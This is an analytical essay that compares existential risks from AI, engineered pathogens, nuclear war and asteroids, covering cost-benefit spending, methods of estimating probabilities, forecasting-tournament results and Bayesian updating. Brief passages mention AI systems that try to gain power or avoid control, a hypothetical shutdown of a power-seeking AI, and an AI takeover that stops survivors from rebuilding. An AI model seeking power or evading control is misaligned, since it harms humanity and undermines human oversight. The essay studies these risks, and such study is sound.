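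Shulman and Thornley propose a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume they would lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They discount it at 7% a year, as if it all came at the end of the decade, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that goes to people already alive, so the benefit to them alone exceeds the cost.

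These are cautious assumptions. The benefits are over 20 times the costs with a reduction of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley think more likely, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate. But the reduction is a judgement, which they support by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and to accept that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They also treat Ord's figure for AI as if every AI catastrophe killed at least 5 billion people, although his definition includes takeovers that most people might survive.

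Their budget is far from proportional to the risks. The itemised costs come to about $320 billion, of which about $300 billion is for biological risks. Much of this would pay for vaccines, protective equipment and a network that tests wastewater for new pathogens. Nuclear weapons and AI get at most $10 billion each, even though AI is the largest risk in their calculation.

That doesn't mean they think biological risk matters most, since some measures cost more than others. Using their cautious assumptions, we can calculate how much each part of the budget would have to reduce risk to pay for itself. The $10 billion for AI would have to lower the decade's total risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or roughly 0.15% of the risk from AI. The $300 billion for biology would have to lower it by about 0.046 points, or around 15% of Ord's figure for engineered pandemics. On this basis, the AI safety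 spending is easier to justify, although it is a thirtieth of the biology budget.

The biological measures have benefits besides preventing extinction, however. Shulman and Thornley, like Carlsmith, use a figure of $16 trillion for the cost of Covid-19 to the United States. At that figure, reducing the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. Governments could justify most of the budget this way without any forecast of extinction. There has been no AI disaster of that size, so the case for spending on AI safety depends much more on forecasts.

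The assumption that risk is spread evenly over ten decades now looks doubtful for AI. If AI that can replace the best human researchers arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, much more of the century's AI risk falls within this decade. That would strengthen the case for spending on AI safety soon, if there are enough useful projects to fund.

The $400 billion is about 0.1% of American economic output over ten years. At that scale, Martin and Pindyck's warning about costs that multiply hardly matters, and the government could fund work on all three hazards without choosing between them. The warning would matter if governments tried to spend 15.8% of GDP on AI safety, the share recommended in Jones's main example, and similar amounts on other risks.

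Shulman and Thornley think a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as one that gave enormous weight to future generations. It would also be easier for voters to accept, because they wouldn't have to pay much more than the protection is worth to them. The two policies differ mainly on spending that does little for people alive today, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley want governments to fund these only to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for the sake of later generations.

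## What evidence would show which risk is largest?

To find out which hazard is largest, we need evidence that would look different depending on the answer. We have a lot of this evidence for asteroids and very little for AI. A government can still fund some protection against every hazard without ranking them.

### Methods behind the estimates

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published probability claims about 13 hazards. They also informally rated ten methods for estimating probabilities, including some that nobody had yet applied to existential risk. The review first came out in 2020, before the tournament.

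| Method | Hazards studied | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments | Existential risk in general | Very low | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Volcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and others | Low | Low |
| Fault trees | Nuclear war, AI | Medium | Low |
| Bayesian networks | None | High to medium | High |
| Adapted large-scale models | Pandemics, climate, asteroids | High | High |
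| One person's opinion | Climate, asteroids, nuclear war, total risk | Low to medium | Very low |
| Opinion surveys | AI, nuclear war, total risk | Medium | Low |
| Opinions weighted by past accuracy or reputation | None | Low to medium | Low |
| Structured expert discussion | Pandemics, nuclear war, total risk | High to medium | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Existential risk in general | Medium | Low |

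The best-known analytical argument, the doomsday argument, is that we are unlikely to be among the first 5% of all humans who will ever live, so humanity probably doesn't have an extremely long future. One version gives a 20% chance of extinction within a century, and another gives less than a 2.5% chance within 5,100 years.

A fault tree works backwards from a disaster through the combinations of failures that could cause it. A Bayesian network also records how each failure changes the probability of the others, so it can account for failures that share a cause. In the Delphi technique, experts give estimates, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, then revise their estimates.

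About 45% of the sources relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on AI. The highest-rated method, adapting a large model, requires a good existing model, and nobody has one for an AI takeover. A ranking that puts AI above asteroids therefore compares opinions about AI with astronomers' models of orbits. The ranking may still be right, but new evidence could change the AI estimate far more than the asteroid estimate.

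Similar models can give very different estimates. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that influenza research causes a pandemic. Both multiply the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that biosecurity then fails, but the results differ by a factor of more than ten million.

The chance of a mistake in the analysis can also outweigh a tiny calculated risk, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg show in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) with safety calculations for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. But this is unlikely to change where asteroids rank. Their risk would match the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI if, for example, there were a 1% chance that astronomers are badly wrong and a 38% chance of extinction this century if they are. Humanity's long survival makes that very implausible.

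Beard and colleagues recommend more structured discussion, especially about AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study with 272 experts, can help rank AI risks against one another but not against nuclear war or pandemics, because it covers only AI.

### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

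Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results of three language model tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
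| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results aren't independent, since faster AI progress in general would raise all of them. If they were independent, they would be about 65 times more likely under the experts' forecasts than under the superforecasters'. The experts' real advantage is therefore smaller, but it is still the clearest difference between the groups so far.

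The forecasters did not underestimate technology in general, since they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, while the actual amount was 0.01 million.

Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than rules that assumed no change or continued the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, so the 38 questions are a poor test of who can foresee a sudden change, such as an AI takeover.

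### Does accuracy now matter for 2100?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster's good record on ordinary questions is almost no evidence of accuracy about extinction. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The second would greatly exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk. Yet under a common scoring rule, each would have to make about 100 million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

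That figure is so high partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores separately. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every question were about an event with a true chance below 1%. The tournament asked far fewer than 1,000 questions, and not all of them were about rare events, so it still asked too few.

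Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that short-term results show whose picture of AI is better, because someone repeatedly surprised by AI progress is a less reliable guide to where it will lead. Hickman worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, and before that for the Forecasting Research Institute, so she had an interest in forecasting being useful. As an example, she cites Metaculus users' forecasts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which they gave a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and about 70% two weeks before it happened. Those forecasts were good, but they concerned an event only weeks away.

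Both arguments are partly right, because a forecast for 2100 combines several beliefs and short-term questions test only some of them. A superforecaster who gave a low figure because they expected AI to improve slowly should now raise it, but the result of a mathematics competition is much less relevant to a forecast based on the belief that humans are hard to exterminate. Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions did not correlate with their views on existential risk, which is what we'd expect if those questions mostly tested other things.

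The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts put it at 9%. The answers will also show whether the people who were accurate over three years are still accurate over eight.

### How two forecasters would react to the same evidence

Suppose two forecasters put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 0.4% and 3%, close to the medians for superforecasters and specialists respectively. To work out how evidence should change their minds, we can treat each forecast as an average of two hypotheses, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is. Under the high-risk hypothesis, AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, and under the low-risk hypothesis, it has a 0.1% chance. The forecaster at 0.4% then gives the high-risk hypothesis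 a 3% probability, because 3% × 10% + 97% × 0.1% is about 0.4%. The forecaster at 3% gives it a 29% probability.

Now they both see something that is three times as likely if the high-risk hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × 3.

The sceptic's belief in the high-risk hypothesis rises from 3% to about 9%, and the worried forecaster's from 29% to 55%. Their forecasts of extinction rise to 0.9% and 5.6%. The table shows what happens if they see more observations of equal strength, all pointing the same way. A reassuring observation is three times as likely under the low-risk hypothesis as under the high-risk one.

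| Observations | Sceptic, alarming evidence | Worried forecaster, alarming evidence | Sceptic, reassuring evidence | Worried forecaster, reassuring evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 3.0% | 0.40% | 3.00% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 5.6% | 0.20% | 1.30% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 7.9% | 0.13% | 0.54% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 9.2% | 0.11% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 7.2% | 9.7% | 0.10% | 0.15% |
| 5 | 8.8% | 9.9% | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Alarming evidence at first widens the gap between the two forecasts, from 2.6 percentage points to 5.6 after two observations. The forecasts come within about one point of each other only after five such observations, which together are 243 times as likely under the high-risk hypothesis. Two reassuring observations are enough to bring them within half a point.

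This assumes that the observations are independent and that both forecasters agree on how strong each one is. A sceptic might instead see a misbehaving AI as an ordinary software fault, equally likely under both hypotheses, and not change their forecast at all. Karger and colleagues say that the lack of movement in the tournament would be puzzling if the participants had reasoned in this Bayesian way. But even careful Bayesians might barely change their forecasts if they mostly exchanged arguments they already knew.

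Bayesian reasoning also limits how far one event can move a forecast. A forecaster's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they would hold if the event did and didn't happen, weighted by the chance of each. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts existential risk from AI at 1 in a million and sees a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. After such an attack, the sceptic would raise that estimate to 1 in 1,000. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to 1 in 1,000 implies a risk of at least 1 in 100,000 today. Starting from 1 in a million, the sceptic could move to 1 in 10,000 at most. But Hickman is right that people learn most from events they didn't expect. Her worried forecaster, who already sees an 80% chance of the attack, would raise their estimate only from 10% to 10.2%.

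### Observations that would change the ranking

AI's share of the total risk depends on the estimate for every hazard, but some estimates affect it more than others. AI accounts for 53% of the sum of Ord's estimates. If nuclear war were ten times as dangerous as he thinks, that share would fall only to 50%, whereas halving the AI estimate would reduce it to 36%. In the superforecasters' estimates, nuclear weapons would match AI if they were about five times as dangerous. Evidence about nuclear war could therefore change which risk is largest in their estimates, but probably not in Ord's.

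These are the observations that would probably matter most:

| Hazard | Observation | Is anyone collecting it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Whether capable systems try to gain power or avoid control | Partly, in tests by AISI and METR |
| AI | Whether people contain a serious AI failure | Developers and governments study incidents, but none has been catastrophic |
| Biological | How much AI helps untrained people to make a dangerous pathogen | Partly, in trials and expert panels |
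| Biological | How often laboratory infections happen and spread | Only incompletely |
| Nuclear | Whether a first nuclear strike leads to a large war | No cases between nuclear-armed states |
| Nuclear | How much soot burning cities would send into the stratosphere | Mostly in simulations |

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters and collected 75 questions whose answers would change people's forecasts of extinction from AI. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their own forecasts. The questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Eight people is a small sample, but such a large difference suggests that most public forecasting questions about AI are the wrong ones for judging extinction risk.

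One of the most informative questions is whether somebody will shut down an AI system before 2050 because it seeks power. Users of the prediction market Manifold gave this a 66% chance. If that probability is right, a shutdown could raise a consistent forecast of extinction by half at most, because people already expect it. The absence of a shutdown could change the forecast much more. Another useful question on Manifold is whether there will be an AI catastrophe before 2050 and whether the response will be sufficient. It distinguishes a world where AI fails from one where people can't recover from its failures.

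Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) collects forecasts on the four most informative questions and on how each would change the chance of extinction. These forecasts are still opinions, and the tests by AISI and METR provide more direct evidence. But no single test is likely to settle which risk is largest. In the institute's 2023 project, real demonstrations of dangerous abilities mattered most to the sceptics, while the worried participants cared more about progress in alignment research.

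For biological risk, the most useful evidence would come from controlled trials that compare what people can do with and without AI. *Dark Speculation* (2025) cites a 2024 RAND study of this kind on AI's role in planning large biological attacks. Such trials need to be repeated as models improve, and a study of planning covers only a small part of making a weapon. According to *About FRI*, the Forecasting Research Institute also runs panels of experts and forecasters on bioweapons.

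Better records of laboratory infections would help estimate the risk of accidents, since the ten-million-fold disagreement over influenza research comes from how people read the same kind of data. Neither trials nor records would show how many people a modified pathogen could kill, and nobody can safely test that. The tournament's 2030 question on international health emergencies won't help much either. Both groups expected about two emergencies that kill at least 10,000 people, but an ordinary epidemic is weak evidence about one engineered to kill everybody.

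Asking experts is difficult too. In an unpublished study that Beard and colleagues describe, David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people. Many initially disputed that this could happen. After he asked for a fundamental reason why not and had them describe what such a disease would need to be like, only one still called it impossible. None wanted to be quoted, because they thought even discussing the subject could hurt their reputations.

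For nuclear war, near misses provide some of the missing data. Beard and colleagues cite the risk modeller Gordon Woo's argument that near-disasters should count as evidence. For example, if asteroids of a certain size have a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, there is a 67% chance that none will hit in a century, and anyone relying only on the record of impacts would then wrongly conclude that there was no risk. Counting the asteroids that passed close by gives a better estimate.

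Historians have used nuclear false alarms and crises in this way, but these are harder to interpret than asteroids. Ten near misses might mean that nuclear war will eventually happen, or that the safeguards work. To tell which, researchers would need to know how many more things would have had to go wrong each time for war to start, and governments keep many of the relevant records secret.

Near misses don't show whether a nuclear war would be existential. Experiments that burn buildings and measure the smoke would help estimate how much smoke such a war would produce, which is one step in calculating the risk. The last step is estimating whether survivors would recover. A United Nations panel due to report in 2027 will review what scientists know about the effects of nuclear war.

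### Would humanity recover?

The chance of recovery affects the existential risk from every hazard that could leave survivors, and it can change which risk is largest. Suppose the same fraction of survivable catastrophes permanently ruined humanity's future, whatever the hazard. Adding the probability of those ruinous catastrophes to the superforecasters' probability of extinction gives a rough existential risk for each hazard.

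| Survivable catastrophes with no recovery | AI | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.38% | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.40% | 0.11% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 0.47% | 0.27% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 0.73% | 0.86% | 0.17% |

Nuclear weapons become a larger risk than AI if the fraction exceeds about 14%. That threshold seems high, because the tournament counted any event that killed over a tenth of humanity, which could leave almost 90% of people alive. On the specialists' figures, AI is the larger risk whatever the fraction. The fraction probably also differs between hazards. Survivors of a nuclear war could rebuild once it ended, but an AI that had taken control might prevent survivors from rebuilding.

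We have very little evidence on recovery. When past societies collapsed and others took their place, neighbouring societies had kept their crops, tools and knowledge, but a global collapse might leave no such neighbours. Studies of how to grow food without trade or sunlight are useful for the first few years, but we also need to know whether a small population could rebuild industry over centuries. Researchers could study which technologies isolated communities lost, how long machines and records last without maintenance, and whether people could restart industry with the fuels and ores that remain. These studies would not test recovery directly, but they could show whether a figure like 14% is reasonable.

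Cremer and Kemp (2021) write in *Democratising Risk* that it is an open historical question whether one global catastrophe could fundamentally change humanity's course. They conclude that nobody knows enough to separate existential catastrophes neatly from lesser ones. They also object to assuming that a future without industry or agriculture would be a failure, because that judgment depends on what people value. If they are right, researchers could learn exactly how likely recovery is and still disagree about how much it matters.

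### Are such probabilities meaningful?

Some critics think nobody should assign probabilities to these hazards. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they have no sound basis for estimating them. *Dark Speculation* applies this kind of argument to the most advanced AI. On this view, nobody can list all the possible outcomes, so a probability of human extinction from AI would be a guess.

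Cremer and Kemp add that a number makes a guess look scientific. They say it is unclear how anyone could check Ord's 1 in 6, though the press has repeated it widely. They also think this approach favours speculative hazards. Scientists have enough data on climate change to rule out many routes to extinction, but they can't rule out imagined routes for an AI that nobody has built. AI can therefore rank first because people know less about it. The warning is fair, but a lack of data means only that the ranking could change a lot. It doesn't show that a hazard is small, as mirror life illustrates.

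Narayanan and Kapoor make the more political objection that governments have to justify burdensome restrictions to people who disagree with them, and can't do so by citing a forecaster's intuition. They accept estimates for asteroids, which are based on physics and thousands of small impacts, but find no comparable evidence for AI. They prefer policies that are useful even if the risk from AI is negligible. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI would increase it, and that policies should also work if the risk is high.

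Hickman argues that policymakers can't avoid estimates, because every choice between risks implies one. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on AI safety, which would cut AI risk by 1%, or on arms control, which would cut nuclear risk by 3%. If it wants to prevent as much existential risk as possible and chooses AI safety, it is acting as if the existential risk from AI were more than three times that from nuclear war. Stating this estimate openly lets other people challenge it. Words such as "unlikely" are a poor substitute for numbers, because people interpret them very differently.

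This is a good reply, but it proves less than Hickman suggests. The government's choice implies only that one risk is more than three times the other, and doesn't show how large either is. And if the government chose AI safety for other reasons, such as better consumer products, its choice isn't evidence about extinction risk.

*The Economics of p(doom)* calculates how much risk a planner should accept instead of predicting the probability of doom, so we need to know only whether the real risk is above or below that limit. But the limit is also uncertain, because it depends heavily on how the model values life.

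Another option is to use ranges. Beard and colleagues describe a method that would let someone say the evidence gives 30% support to humanity surviving for 1,000 years and 10% to it dying out, with the other 60% uncommitted. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly suggests looking for measures that work under many plausible conditions when nobody can estimate the final probability precisely.

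Ranges are enough to rank some risks but not others. Suppose someone's range is 0.1% to 10% for AI, 0.01% to 0.5% for nuclear war and at most 0.001% for asteroids. AI is then at least 100 times as dangerous as asteroids. But AI could be from a fifth to 1,000 times as dangerous as nuclear war, so this person can't say whether the $1 billion should go to AI safety or arms control.
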